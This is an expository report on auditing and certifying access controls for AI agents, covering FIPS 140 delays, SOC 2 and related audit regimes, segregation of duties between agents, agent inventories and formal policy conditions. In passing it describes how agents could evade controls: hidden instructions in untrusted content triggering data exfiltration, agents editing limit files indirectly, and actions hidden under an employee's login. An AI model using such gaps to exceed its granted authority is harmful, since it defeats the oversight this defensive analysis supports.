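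Failures like these become public, while the flaws that laboratories catch usually do not. In an early NIST tally, 80 of the 164 cryptographic modules that laboratories tested had security flaws, although vendors had presumably thought them ready. This is good evidence that outside testing finds faults that designers miss. It is weaker evidence that certified products are much safer overall, because the tally does not count the flaws that remained. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office criticised the American Common Criteria scheme for having no measures of its own effectiveness.

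### Delay

On 30 November 2026, NIST's *Modules In Process List* included 181 cryptographic modules. The number in process may be higher, because NIST's *Modules In Process* describes listing as voluntary. Of the 172 entries the list names, 52 were waiting for a laboratory to resolve comments, so government reviewers are not the only cause of delay.

A module can still spend most of its time in FIPS 140 validation waiting for the review to start. An Amazon module took 377 days to reach the final stage, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. It waited 329 of those days for a review that then took 25 days. An Intel module that sec-certs also tracked waited 250 days out of 341.

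Validation delays affect security as well as cost, because a certificate applies to a particular version of a product. When a vendor fixes a flaw, it creates a new version. Until that version is validated, customers who must use validated products may have to choose between the certified version and the fixed one. NIST (2023) acknowledges that demand for fixes and patches has outpaced its validation model.

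In June 2019 Yubico, which makes small hardware keys for logging in, announced that some of its validated devices generated random values that were partly predictable just after power-up. The fault came from data left over from self-tests that the standard requires. Yubico's ordinary keys did not have the fault, so customers who had chosen the validated product were worse off until Yubico replaced it.

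To shorten the queue, NIST offered provisional validation in February 2024 to modules submitted before that year. By then, only 19 modules had completed validation under the new standard, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*. The interim certificates last two years and give less assurance because the review is less rigorous, as atsec's *The NCCoE’s Automation of CMVP* notes.

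NIST's longer-term response is to automate testing. Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026) describe tools that organisations would use to test their own products against FIPS 140-3 and report the results directly to NIST. This would return some of the testing to vendors. Fixed tests give vendors less choice over what to examine, but they do not by themselves prevent selective reporting.

### What carries over to an agent's enforcement point

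Anderson wanted the reference monitor to check any program that runs on a user's behalf, whether or not the user wrote it. An AI agent is such a program. Its language model is far harder to validate than the operating systems Anderson gave up on, and its supplier may replace it at any time. But evaluators can test the $200 limit at the payment gateway without understanding the model, and their result stays valid as long as the gateway and everything connected to it stay the same.

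Those connections change often. The retailer may add a tool for store credit or give the agent a second payment credential, and either could create a route to money that bypasses the gateway. A certificate for the gateway cannot rule this out, so someone has to list every route to money in the retailer's deployed system, and list them again after each change.

The assumption that administrators will follow policy also becomes harder to accept. An agent that can edit the gateway's rules or issue itself credentials is in effect an administrator, and a language model may not always follow policy. An evaluator should therefore treat the agent as a potentially hostile user, even if the retailer considers it a trusted employee.

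A small mechanism cannot make decisions that depend on meaning. The gateway can compare $450 with $200, but it cannot tell whether a reply to one customer reveals another customer's address. The retailer could have a second language model read every outgoing email. Other software could ensure that this check always runs and that the agent cannot alter it, which would satisfy two of Anderson's requirements. The check would fail the third, because nobody can analyse a language model thoroughly enough to be sure it is correct. Evaluators could only run tests to estimate how often the model makes mistakes, and they would have to repeat them whenever it changed.

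A cruder rule may be better for some of these decisions. If the mail service sends order details only to the email address on the order, an evaluator can verify the rule completely. The rule will inconvenience a customer who writes from a new address, and it won't stop the agent from putting the wrong order in an email to the right person. That inconvenience is probably worth accepting to protect a home address.

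The gateway has to keep a running total of refunds for each order to catch a large refund split into smaller ones. Storing these totals requires more code, which makes the gateway harder to verify. Even with the totals, evaluators have no general method for deciding whether any sequence of permitted operations could give an agent a right it should not have.

If the gateway has a certificate, the retailer's auditor should first check that the version and settings in the security target match those in use. If they do, the auditor can rely on much of the laboratory's work and spend the time saved on the connections around the gateway. An audit of the quarter is still needed to establish how the gateway handled that period's 40,000 actions, because the certificate does not cover them.

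## How access controls in running organisations are audited

Even a certified payment gateway will accept an approval from someone who left the retailer last month if nobody has closed their account. The retailer's staff must close accounts every time someone leaves. Auditors have tested controls like this for decades, and most of their methods also work on AI agents' accounts.

### Testing one control in four ways

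Suppose the retailer requires managers to tell the IT department when an employee leaves, and the IT department to disable the account within 24 hours. During the quarter, 24 employees left, some of whom could approve refunds above $200. An auditor can test the control by asking about it, watching someone perform it, reading its records or performing it again. The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US audit regulator's standard for auditing listed companies' financial controls, ranks these procedures by how much evidence they ordinarily produce.

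*Inquiry*, which means asking people, produces the least evidence. An IT manager may sincerely say that her team always closes accounts the day someone leaves, but she only knows about the leavers whose managers told her. She would probably give the same answer if the process had broken down, so her answer is weak evidence that the control works. Under the PCAOB's standard, inquiry alone is never sufficient evidence that a control is effective. It is still useful for finding out where to look, for example by asking who closes accounts when the usual administrator is on holiday. It may also be enough to update a conclusion based on stronger tests from earlier in the year, if there is little risk that the control has stopped working since.

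*Observation* provides somewhat better evidence. The auditor watches an administrator disable an account, which shows that she knows how to do it and that the system responds. But she knows she is being watched, and one afternoon is weak evidence about the rest of the quarter.

*Inspection* of records can cover the whole quarter, but the auditor has to start from the right list. Payroll records show 24 leavers, but IT has tickets for only 22 because two managers never told IT about the departures. IT closed the 22 reported accounts within a day. The other two are still open, and an auditor who checked only the tickets would miss them. After finding them through payroll, the auditor would check whether either account was used to approve a refund after its owner left. In a company with thousands of leavers, the auditor would examine a sample, whose size depends on the conclusion it has to support.

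*Reperformance* usually gives the strongest evidence. Suppose the retailer also compares payroll's list of leavers with its active accounts every month, and a supervisor signs the result. The signature doesn't prove that anyone did the check, or did it correctly, but the auditor can extract both lists from the systems and run the comparison again. If the supervisor recorded no leavers with active accounts and the auditor finds two, the monthly check failed. However, repeating a check also repeats any flaws in its design. If the payment service keeps its own list of users and the monthly comparison leaves it out, the auditor's version will miss the same accounts.

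### Design, operation and deviations

A control has *design effectiveness* if it would do its job when competent people with the necessary authority ran it as described. The retailer's rule fails this test if it covers only employees, because temporary agency workers also have accounts but never appear on the payroll. IT could follow the rule perfectly and still leave those accounts open.

*Operating effectiveness* means that the control worked over a stated period. To test this, PCAOB auditors check whether it ran as designed and whether the person running it had the authority and competence to do so. The two accounts without tickets are *deviations*, which are tested instances in which a control did not work as required.

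A control can have deviations and still be effective, since no control gives absolute assurance. Two failures in 24 would worry most auditors, but the judgement also depends on what the open accounts can do. An account that can read the staff newsletter matters less than one that can approve refunds. Severity also depends on what the deficiency could reasonably have allowed, so the retailer can't dismiss the problem by showing that nobody used the accounts.

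The retailer might reply that its monthly comparison makes up for the failure because, if it works, it will eventually find the open accounts. But someone who has left could approve refunds for up to a month before then, so the auditor has to ask whether the comparison is quick and precise enough to prevent a serious loss.

### Access reviews, privileged accounts and separate duties

People who change jobs within a company also tend to keep their old permissions. To catch this, many organisations hold *user-access reviews*, in which managers periodically receive a list of their staff's permissions and mark which ones to keep. An auditor checks that the list came from the system itself and included every account, that the reviewer knew enough to judge it, and that IT removed what the reviewer rejected. Even with a complete record, a review probably achieved very little if the manager approved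 300 permissions in four minutes.

*Privileged accounts* need closer attention because they can change other controls. At the retailer, an administrator might be able to raise the $200 limit, create a new user or delete a log. The auditor counts these accounts and checks whether each belongs to a named person and whether someone other than the administrators reviews what they do. If three administrators share a password, the auditor cannot tell from the log which of them changed the limit.

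*Segregation of duties* is the rule that no single person or agent may perform two steps that together permit fraud or serious error. Someone who can both create a supplier's invoice and approve its payment could pay a company that doesn't exist. Auditors usually test the rule by listing conflicting pairs of permissions and searching for accounts that hold both. A small company may not have enough staff to separate every pair, in which case PCAOB auditors evaluate what it does instead, such as having the owner read every bank statement.

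### Who sets the criteria and what comes out

The four procedures are much the same everywhere, but the rules around them differ. The table compares the main American regimes and the card industry's international regime.

| Regime | Who sets the criteria | Who tests | Period covered | What is issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 404 | Management picks a recognised framework, usually COSO's | Management, then an outside audit firm at larger listed companies | Effectiveness at the financial year-end | Management's assessment and the auditor's opinion, both public |
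| SOC 2 Type 1 | The accountants' institute AICPA; the company chooses its own controls | Independent accounting firm | A single date | Opinion on the description of the system and the design of its controls |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Same as Type 1 | Same as Type 1 | A period, often three to twelve months | Opinion that also covers operation, with the tests and their results |
| PCI DSS | A council founded by the card companies | Approved assessor for the largest merchants; many smaller ones assess themselves | Yearly | Report or questionnaire, with an attestation of compliance |
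| FedRAMP | US government, from NIST's catalogue of controls | Accredited outside assessor | Before authorization, then yearly, with monitoring in between | Assessment report, which federal officials use to decide on authorization |

Congress has required public companies to keep adequate accounting controls since 1977. According to the Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019), the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 added a requirement that management at most of these companies assess the controls every year. Section 404(b) of the Act also requires a report from an independent auditor, though many smaller companies are exempt. Congress passed the Act after a series of accounting scandals, which the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 2*, since superseded, describes as "spectacular audit failures and corporate malfeasance".

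A section 404 audit covers only controls whose failure could materially distort the company's accounts. The retailer's agents can refund at most $5,000 a day, or about $1.8 million a year. If the retailer is a listed company with billions of dollars in sales, its auditor could reasonably decide not to test the refund limits. The auditor would have even less reason to test whether the email agent reveals home addresses. A reader of a clean opinion on the retailer's "internal control" could easily assume that it covers both.

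SOC 2 is closer to what the retailer's business partners want to know. It is the usual report for companies that run services for others. It must cover security, and can also cover availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. According to *SOC 2 Type 1 & 2*, a guide by the vendor Nexurion, a Type 1 report assesses whether controls were designed, and a Type 2 report assesses whether they operated effectively over a period. An auditor could therefore accept the retailer's rule for leavers in a Type 1 report without checking what happened to the 24 accounts.

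SOC 2 gives companies considerable freedom in how they meet its criteria. The AICPA publishes "points of focus" under each criterion. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* notes that the 2022 revision added one about immediately restricting access when remote staff leave. But a company's controls need not address every point, as Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains. The company and its auditor decide whether the controls materially meet the criterion itself.

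PCI DSS, which protects payment-card data, is more prescriptive. Companies must revoke a leaver's access immediately and review user accounts at least every six months. The retailer's 24-hour rule might therefore satisfy a SOC 2 auditor but fail under PCI DSS. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US federal agencies, sets a limit in hours for removing a leaver's access and requires more frequent reviews of privileged accounts than of ordinary ones.

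Prescriptive rules make results easier to compare and leave the auditee less room to choose an easy target, but they fit unusual systems badly. PCI DSS lets companies meet many requirements in their own way if they can show that the result is as good, and since 2025 FedRAMP has been developing a route called 20x that relies more on automated evidence. Neither regime would test whether the retailer's refunds were justified, and a refund can go to the wrong customer without exposing any card numbers.

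### The kinds of opinion

An *unqualified* opinion means the controls, in the auditor's view, met the criteria in all material respects. A *qualified* opinion means they did so with a stated exception, such as a failure to remove access from people who had left. An *adverse* opinion means the failures were too serious or widespread for a qualified opinion, and a *disclaimer* means the auditor could not get enough evidence to give any opinion.

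SOC 2 auditors can use all four opinions, but section 404 auditors have fewer options. If they find even one *material weakness*, a deficiency that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material error in the accounts, the PCAOB requires an adverse opinion. If the company restricts the auditor's work, the auditor must disclaim an opinion or withdraw. Because these rules don't allow exceptions, a company can't withhold the payment system's records and still get a clean opinion on everything else.

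An auditor can find problems and still issue an unqualified opinion. A SOC 2 Type 2 report with an unqualified opinion can list several deviations in its test results, so a buyer has to read the results as well as the opinion. Section 404 auditors are not allowed to report that they found no deficiencies less severe than a material weakness, because they did not design the audit to find them. They must also warn in their reports that controls that worked at year-end may later become inadequate.

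A PCI DSS assessor records whether each requirement is in place, and a FedRAMP assessor reports the remaining risks to officials, who decide whether to accept them. Neither report contains an accountant's opinion. The quality of all these reports varies with the firm that produces them. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* links the growing volume of SOC 2 work to a need for closer attention to quality.

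### Two agents and one payment

Suppose the retailer adds two agents to pay its suppliers. One works in the purchasing system, where it can create orders and submit invoices but cannot approve payments. The other works in the finance system, where it can approve an invoice that matches an order but cannot create either document. The kettle supplier accidentally emails a second copy of an $8,000 invoice that the retailer has already paid. The purchasing agent treats it as a new invoice, finds no open order, creates one to match and submits the invoice. The finance agent finds that the invoice matches the order and approves the payment.

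Two agents together created and approved a payment that the retailer did not owe, yet both pass their access reviews. The manager who reviews the purchasing system correctly passes the first agent because it can't approve payments, and the manager who reviews the finance system correctly passes the second because it can't create invoices. A search for accounts with conflicting permissions also finds nothing, because neither agent has both permissions.

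Separating duties between two people works because they are unlikely to make the same mistake or to agree to steal. A finance employee might remember the invoice or call the warehouse to ask whether any kettles had arrived. The payables agent only checked one document from the purchasing agent against another. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) adds that the risk grows if agents share a model, because a single flaw can then affect all of them, whereas people with different perspectives naturally check one another. Giving two agents separate accounts does not prevent them from sharing a flaw.

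The usual test can be extended to cover the case. Let P(x) be the set of permissions that account x holds. An auditor normally confirms that no single account holds both conflicting permissions:

{create, approve} ⊄ P(x), for every account x

For agents, the auditor can also pool the permissions of all the accounts that one person or program can direct. If a coordinating program gives instructions to both of the retailer's agents, the relevant set is P(purchasing) ∪ P(payables), which contains both permissions. The same set applies to an engineer who can edit both agents' instructions, even one with no account in either system.

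This wider test will flag many acceptable arrangements, because a coordinating program is supposed to direct several agents. Each flagged conflict is a reason to check what the approval depended on. If the payables agent had been required to find a matching delivery in a warehouse record that the purchasing agent could not edit, the duplicate invoice would have been rejected. A person's approval could serve the same purpose if the person consulted something other than the agents' own documents.

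*Controlling the Agentic Finance Function*, by the consultancy Uniqus, warns against letting one system identity propose, justify and post a credit to a customer. The retailer's refund agent does essentially this, through a single account, for every refund up to $200. Management may reasonably accept that to save staff time, since the agent's limits cap the loss at $5,000 a day, but the auditor should then treat those limits as the main control and test them accordingly.

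*Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026) describes a larger case, in which agents on four platforms handled a technology company's sales, revenue entries, purchasing and commissions. Every agent passed its platform's access review, and no control raised an alarm for nine months. An internal audit then found 87 deals on which the company had paid more in commission than it earned after outside costs. Acciarri and Sullivan, who work at the accounting firm PwC, do not name the company or make clear whether it exists, so the case is best read as an illustration.

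The case is also only partly a failure of segregation of duties. A commission plan that ignores outside costs could lose money with human staff too, though someone might have noticed sooner. More usefully, the article suggests that any company with agents test itself by picking one transaction at random and reconstructing every step across every system. The retailer could not do this if its two payment agents shared one service account, because the logs would not distinguish between them. KPMG warns about shared accounts for the same reason.

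Agents also complicate the routine tests. If the employee who built the purchasing agent leaves, disabling her login may not stop the agent, which can have its own credentials. The retailer needs a list of agents and their owners before it can apply its rule for leavers. Access reviews also become harder, because a manager usually knows what an employee does but may have little idea which permissions an agent will need next week.

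Auditors generally consider automated controls less risky than manual ones, provided the company manages changes to its software well. This is reasonable for a fixed rule at the payment gateway, which treats identical requests identically, but it is a mistake for an approval that an agent decides by interpreting documents. The agent's decision can vary with the wording of an email, so Acciarri and Sullivan recommend continuous monitoring and broader samples.

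### What audit bodies have said about agents

Most existing criteria are broad enough to cover an agent's account. The SOC 2 criteria require companies to consider least privilege and segregation of duties when they grant access, and PCI DSS requires periodic reviews of the accounts that applications use. FedRAMP's controls also cover accounts that do not belong to people. In August 2025 NIST, which writes the catalogue of controls that FedRAMP uses, proposed adapting those controls to AI systems, with separate versions for single agents and for groups of agents.

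The SOC 2 criteria cover less of what an agent does with its access. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* argues that SOC 2's scope excludes agent-specific risks, such as instructions hidden in the text agents read. Baker Tilly is more optimistic, arguing that companies can fit AI risks into the existing SOC 2 framework. Both can be right, because much depends on what the company includes in its system description. A diligent SOC 2 auditor could test whether a customer's email can make the refund agent exceed its authority, but the criteria do not specifically require it.

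For financial audits, the most relevant new guidance is *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) from COSO, the group of professional bodies whose framework most section 404 audits use. According to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*, COSO's advice includes keeping an inventory of uses, restricting access to tools and plugins, controlling changes to prompts and settings, and deciding how much human review and segregation of duties each use needs according to its risk. The guidance explains how to apply the existing framework and does not create a separate standard for agents.

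The PCAOB adopted its current standard for control audits in 2007, long before companies had AI agents. It asked for public comment in 2026, but the account of that request by CalCPA, the Californian accountants' society, mainly covers auditors' own use of AI. CalCPA says existing standards still largely govern that use.

In late October 2026, the AICPA proposed new criteria for SOC 2 audits and invited comments until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). In November it proposed changes to the rules for describing the audited system (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). KPMG expects the new criteria to include more on AI (*The future of SOC reporting*). The description rules may be just as important, since an auditor is unlikely to test an agent that the company's description does not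 mention.

Until those changes take effect, a company that relies on a supplier's report has to check whether the report covers the supplier's agents. KPMG warns that standard SOC 1 reports, which cover supplier controls relevant to customers' financial reporting, may not address agents' risks. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) tell auditors to check whether a SOC 2 report covered AI risks and whether the company formally defined and approved each agent's role, actions and interfaces. The guidelines also call for a new or updated assessment after significant changes, which would suit agents better than a fixed annual assessment.

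Some auditors now offer certificates for agents. The best known is AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025. According to Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that sells these audits, an outside auditor reviews the agent's production code, settings and logs, while the underwriting company tests the agent with thousands of adversarial prompts. The underwriting company repeats technical tests every quarter. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reported that the AICPA and the same company announced an assurance certification in October 2026, which they called the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents.

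AIUC-1 tests an agent's behaviour more thoroughly than SOC 2 does, but it lets the vendor decide what counts as an agent and which one to certify. The retailer could certify its purchasing agent and its payables agent separately, and both could deserve to pass. Unless the scope also included the handoff between them, neither audit would have to cover the duplicate invoice.

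## What an audit of an agent system must cover

The duplicate kettle invoice could go undetected despite two separate certificates because nobody had looked at the whole payment process before deciding what to audit. To avoid this, an auditor has to know which agents the retailer runs before choosing which to examine.

### The inventory

The inventory lists every agent, its owner, credentials, tools and model version, and the people who can change any of these. The entry for the refund agent might name the head of customer service as its owner. It would also list its credentials for the order database and the payment gateway, its tools for reading orders and paying refunds, the exact release of its model, and the four engineers who can edit its instructions. Help Net Security's *How to use NIST and ISO frameworks to govern AI agents* (2026) would also have the inventory state why the company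 created the agent and when to retire it.

An audit should identify the exact release of the model an agent uses, because a supplier can replace a model without changing the product's name. Tools can change in the same way. Zhou and Zhang describe a proposal called ETDI, in which a tool's provider signs each version of the tool's definition, including the permissions it needs. A company could then tell which version its agent was using.

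The auditor shouldn't rely on an inventory of agents that contains only what people remembered to report. The payment, mail and database services can each export a list of the credentials they accept, and the auditor can match every credential to a person, an ordinary program or an agent. If the payment gateway accepts three credentials from agents and the inventory lists only two, the third might belong to a test copy of the refund agent that engineers set up and forgot. Invoices from model suppliers provide another check because they show which models the company is paying to use.

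Agents on employees' own computers are harder to find. In August 2026 NIST warned that an agent running with a user's full local permissions is difficult to track in a central register, according to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese trade report. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) tell auditors to check whether a company has a process for detecting unapproved AI services, and whether its rules cover internal bots and tools that staff build without writing code. Such a process reduces the number of agents missing from the inventory, but an auditor can rarely be certain that the inventory is complete, so the audit report should explain how the auditor tested it.

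### Questions and evidence

For each agent in the inventory, the auditor needs answers to the questions in this table.

| Item | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Can the company tell which agent acted, and for whom? | A separate credential for each agent, and service records that name the agent and the person |
| Grant | Does the agent's access match what someone decided to give it? | The written grant, compared with the permissions each service actually accepts |
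| Delegation | Can a second agent do more than the first was entitled to pass on? | The second agent's credentials while it does the delegated work |
| Approval | Did a person entitled to decide agree to this exact action? | The request as the person saw it, the answer, and the effect that followed |
| Enforcement | Does software outside the model block forbidden actions? | The rules at each enforcement point, and the results of attempts to break them |
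| Data release | Who can receive the data that the agent reads? | A list of recipients, including suppliers' services, checked against outgoing traffic |
| Revocation and stopping | How quickly does access end, and what happens to unfinished work? | A timed drill, followed by a check of every service the agent uses |
| Records | Can someone reconstruct an action without relying on the agent's account of it? | Logs the agent cannot edit, matched with the payment and mail services' own records |
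| Authority to change the controls | Which people and programs can alter anything above? | Permissions on settings, instructions, rules and logs, with a history of changes |

Most of the other answers depend on identity. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* explains that if an agent works through an employee's login, the log may not show whether the employee took an action, the agent took it on her behalf, or the agent took an unexpected route to finish its task. Joint guidance from CISA and five other agencies warns that a confused deputy with too much access can act under a trusted identity. The result, in words quoted by the software vendor Zuplo in *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents*, is "audit logs that appear legitimate and delay detection".

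To check the grant, the auditor compares the decision with the permissions granted, which are usually broader. NIST warns that moving to modern authorization systems does not automatically fix overly broad access. The auditor should also check how long the access lasts. If a task takes ten minutes and the credential works for a year, the agent has unneeded access for nearly all of that year.

Cancelling a credential is only part of stopping an agent. Zhou and Zhang point out that the effect of revocation depends on how far the work has gone. If the retailer cuts off the email agent's access to orders, the agent may still hold those it has already read. A refund request that has reached the payment service may go through unless that service can cancel it, and nobody can recall an address already emailed to a stranger. The retailer should therefore run its drill while agents are working, and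 the auditor should look for payments and emails that went out after the stop order.

Guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, recommends acting on four layers at once when something goes wrong. The steps include revoking credentials, suspending sessions and blocking outgoing traffic, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026). Many companies may be unable to do this. Zuplo cites an analysis by another vendor, Kiteworks, in which 60% of organisations could not quickly terminate a misbehaving agent. Both companies have products to sell, so the figure is at best a rough indication.

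Good records also need to be accurate, not just protected from editing. If the harness records a refund as paid and the payment service then rejects it, the log will be wrong even if nobody can alter it.

Whoever can change the controls can undo them the day after the audit, and this authority is often indirect. An agent that cannot edit the $200 limit at the payment gateway may be able to edit a shared file from which the gateway loads its limits each night. The auditor therefore has to trace each setting to its source and find out who can change it there. At the retailer, this may include the supplier of the email agent.

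### The policy and the effects it allows

The rows on grant, delegation, enforcement and data release all test the same requirement. Every effect that the implementation allows must lie within the approved policy. Zhou and Zhang write this as:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

The symbols stand for the following:

- P is the approved policy.
- M(P) is what the company uses to put the policy into practice, namely its credentials and enforcement rules.
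- E(M(P)) is the set of all effects that those credentials and rules allow, including effects that have never occurred.
- α is a translation from technical operations into the terms of the policy. It might turn "a message with this text to this address" into "delivery date, sent to the customer".
- ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects that the policy permits.
- ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right.

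Suppose a customer called Ana asks when her kettle will arrive. The retailer's policy permits the email agent to send her the delivery date, so ⟦P⟧ contains one effect:

⟦P⟧ = {(send, delivery date, Ana)}

The system then gives the agent a credential that says only "may send mail". M(P) consists of that credential and the mail service's check that it is valid. E(M(P)) contains every message the agent could send to anyone, including a message that gives Ana's home address to a stranger. The mail service sees only some text and an email address, but α translates the message into the policy's terms:

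(send, home address, stranger) ∉ ⟦P⟧

The condition fails even if the agent has only ever written to Ana. An auditor who read every email from the quarter would find nothing wrong, because the agent never used the excess permission. As Zhou and Zhang note, a normal run can leave excessive access unused. The auditor therefore has to examine what the credentials and rules allow as well as what the agent did. Even 40,000 acceptable actions cannot show that the condition holds, because it fails if the controls allow a single forbidden effect.

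A rule that lets the mail service write only to the address on the order would exclude the stranger but not restrict the content. If the mail service instead filled in a fixed message with the delivery date from the order database, it would restrict both the recipient and the content. The condition would then hold for a single message, but replies would be stiffer and could not answer unusual questions.

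No single effect shows whether an agent broke a policy that limits totals or requires a particular order of events. For such policies, both sets contain histories of effects instead of individual effects. Either of the two $150 refunds that together took the day's total to $5,100 would have been acceptable alone, but a history that contains both violates the policy.

Software can check the condition automatically if three requirements hold. First, the policy and the tool descriptions must use a restricted language in which a computer can always reach an answer. Recipients and amounts fit such a language fairly well, but "a helpful reply that reveals nothing private" does not. Second, the translation α must include every effect an operation might have, so if an address could be a mailing list, α must count everyone who might be on it. Third, the agent must be unable to cause any effect without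 going through the controls. This may be the hardest requirement to establish, since it depends on the inventory and on tests of the running system.

The translation also depends on correct descriptions of the tools. Zhou and Zhang suggest *effect contracts*, which list the data a tool can read, where it can send that data and what it can change. If a contract omits an effect, the check can pass while the system allows something forbidden. For example, the email agent's supplier might start sending drafts to a translation company. The tool would keep its name and accept the same inputs, but customers' details would now reach a company that the retailer never approved. Zhou and Zhang propose comparing code, developers' specifications and network traffic between versions to catch such changes. Their proposal is a direction for research, so auditors cannot yet treat it as a proven method.

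Even a complete proof of the condition would not show that the policy is correct or that the controls allow all the work the policy permits. The retailer's managers, for example, may never have meant to let an agent discuss deliveries. A mail service that never sends anything would satisfy the condition, so the auditor has to test separately whether Ana gets her answer.

### How an accurate audit can mislead

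Brundage and colleagues use the term *abstraction error* for a wrong conclusion about a whole organisation drawn from an examination of one part, though the finding about that part may be correct. They describe four such errors at companies that develop advanced AI models, and each has a close equivalent at the retailer.

*Portfolio blindness* occurs when an auditor examines only the most visible or best-behaved system. AI developers run many versions of their models, including internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. The retailer's engineers may have tested the customer-facing refund agent most, because its failures would embarrass the company, while a copy in the finance department might issue goodwill payments with no daily limit. A clean report on the customer-facing agent would be accurate but would cover little of the retailer's exposure.

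*Configuration drift* is a change in a system's settings, tools or model after the audit, which makes the findings out of date. Brundage and colleagues list many settings that can alter an AI system's behaviour even when its model stays the same, including its instructions, filters, data sources and memory. Some changes affect only certain users or certain times of day. If the retailer sends overnight requests to a cheaper model, an auditor who tests the agent at eleven in the morning will not test that model. An auditor can also miss the live configuration by testing a copy in a development environment without confirming that its settings match the live system.

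Components that are safe individually can also form an unsafe system. Rittenhouse and Johnson warn against giving one agent access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally, because instructions hidden in the content could cause the agent to send the data out. Help Net Security reports that most of this risk disappears if no single component has all three. That advice needs care when components pass data to each other. The retailer's refund agent can open the order database and read customers' emails, but cannot send anything outside the company. The email agent can send messages but cannot open the database. An auditor who looked only at direct access might approve both agents even though the refund agent passes order details to the email agent.

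A poor result for one component also doesn't necessarily mean the whole system is unsafe, because strong controls may keep the overall risk low even if the model has worrying tendencies.

The remaining error, *boundary mismatch*, occurs when an auditor checks a well-defended boundary while a weaker one protects something more important. Brundage and colleagues have in mind a company that secures its public service but leaves its models or training systems exposed. If someone steals a model, they can run it without the public service's safeguards. At the retailer, an auditor might spend two weeks trying to get an excessive refund past the payment gateway, while a dozen contractors can edit the file that sets the gateway's limits.

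Brundage and colleagues conclude that the company as a whole is the most important level for auditors to analyse. This makes sense for an AI developer, whose risks can come from unreleased models, data centres or how its managers make decisions. The retailer probably doesn't need such a broad audit to check its agents' authority. Its auditor could instead list the ways money and customer data can leave the company, then trace each one back to every agent and person able to use it. That would find the finance department's copy and the contractors' access without auditing the entire business.

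To deal with configuration drift, which tracing effects backwards does not address, Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding state the assumptions it depends on and lapse when one of them no longer holds. For example, a finding that the agent cannot refund more than $200 might depend on the version of the gateway's rules and the list of credentials the payment service accepts. If the retailer issues a new payment credential, readers should stop relying on the finding until someone checks it again.

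The auditor may also reach a point where the retailer has no right to investigate further. Reid and colleagues distinguish between systems where one organisation governs every agent, systems where several organisations share agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. The retailer controls the refund agent, but its supplier controls the internal workings of the email agent. The retailer can demand evidence from the supplier only if their contract allows it. Without that evidence, the auditor can still test which emails leave the mail service, but should say that nobody has examined what the supplier does with the data.

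### Which criteria an auditor can use

An auditor needs criteria specific enough that two competent people would reach the same answer from the same evidence. "Agents should have appropriate access" is too vague, because they could disagree about what is appropriate. A criterion such as "The mail service rejects any recipient other than the address on the order" is specific enough. As of December 2026, most published criteria for agents are closer to the vague example.

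NIST's work on agent identity began with the February concept paper, in which Booth and colleagues asked questions but set no requirements. It received more than 600 responses. On 27 October NIST published ten principles in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). Under these principles, every agent has its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable, and it cannot alter the record of its actions, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. The principles address much of the coverage table, but they do not specify how long "temporary" access may last. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all of them.

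NIST plans to follow the principles with a practice guide with worked examples from its laboratory. FedScoop reported that in September NIST's cybersecurity centre outlined a demonstration in a software-development setting, but *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a talk on 10 November, still called the project "planned". On 15 September NIST (2026) completed related guidelines on protecting access tokens, the digital credentials that programs present to one another. The guidelines are not specific to agents, but an auditor can use them to check how an agent's tokens are protected.

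NIST's control overlays could eventually be more useful to auditors, but the overlays for agents do not exist yet. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a "fully-specified" set of controls and guidance, which an organisation gets by adapting a standard baseline to a particular use. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still lists single-agent and multi-agent systems as proposed uses, and the only overlay material available to download there is a January 2026 outline for predictive AI. NIST renamed the project after an executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

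The Cloud Security Alliance offers the most detailed procedures for auditors. In June 2026, it released separate guidelines for companies that build AI applications and companies that buy them. The retailer does both, since it built the refund agent and gets the email agent from a supplier. Each control begins with a short requirement, followed by numbered steps for the auditor. The requirement for agents is "Establish security boundaries for agents".

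For buyers, the auditor checks five things: that the company has a policy on using agents, trains its staff, assesses the risks before it approves a tool, monitors use, and requires suppliers to document their agents' features and controls. Two auditors would probably agree on whether the retailer had done these things. But the retailer could do all of them and still give its email agent a credential that can write to anyone, because none of the five steps includes a test of the boundary itself. The builders' version examines the system somewhat more directly, since it starts with the actions and interfaces that the company has authorized for each agent. Under a different control, the Cloud Security Alliance also tells auditors of builders to look for regular exercises in which testers try to provoke excessive actions by an AI system.

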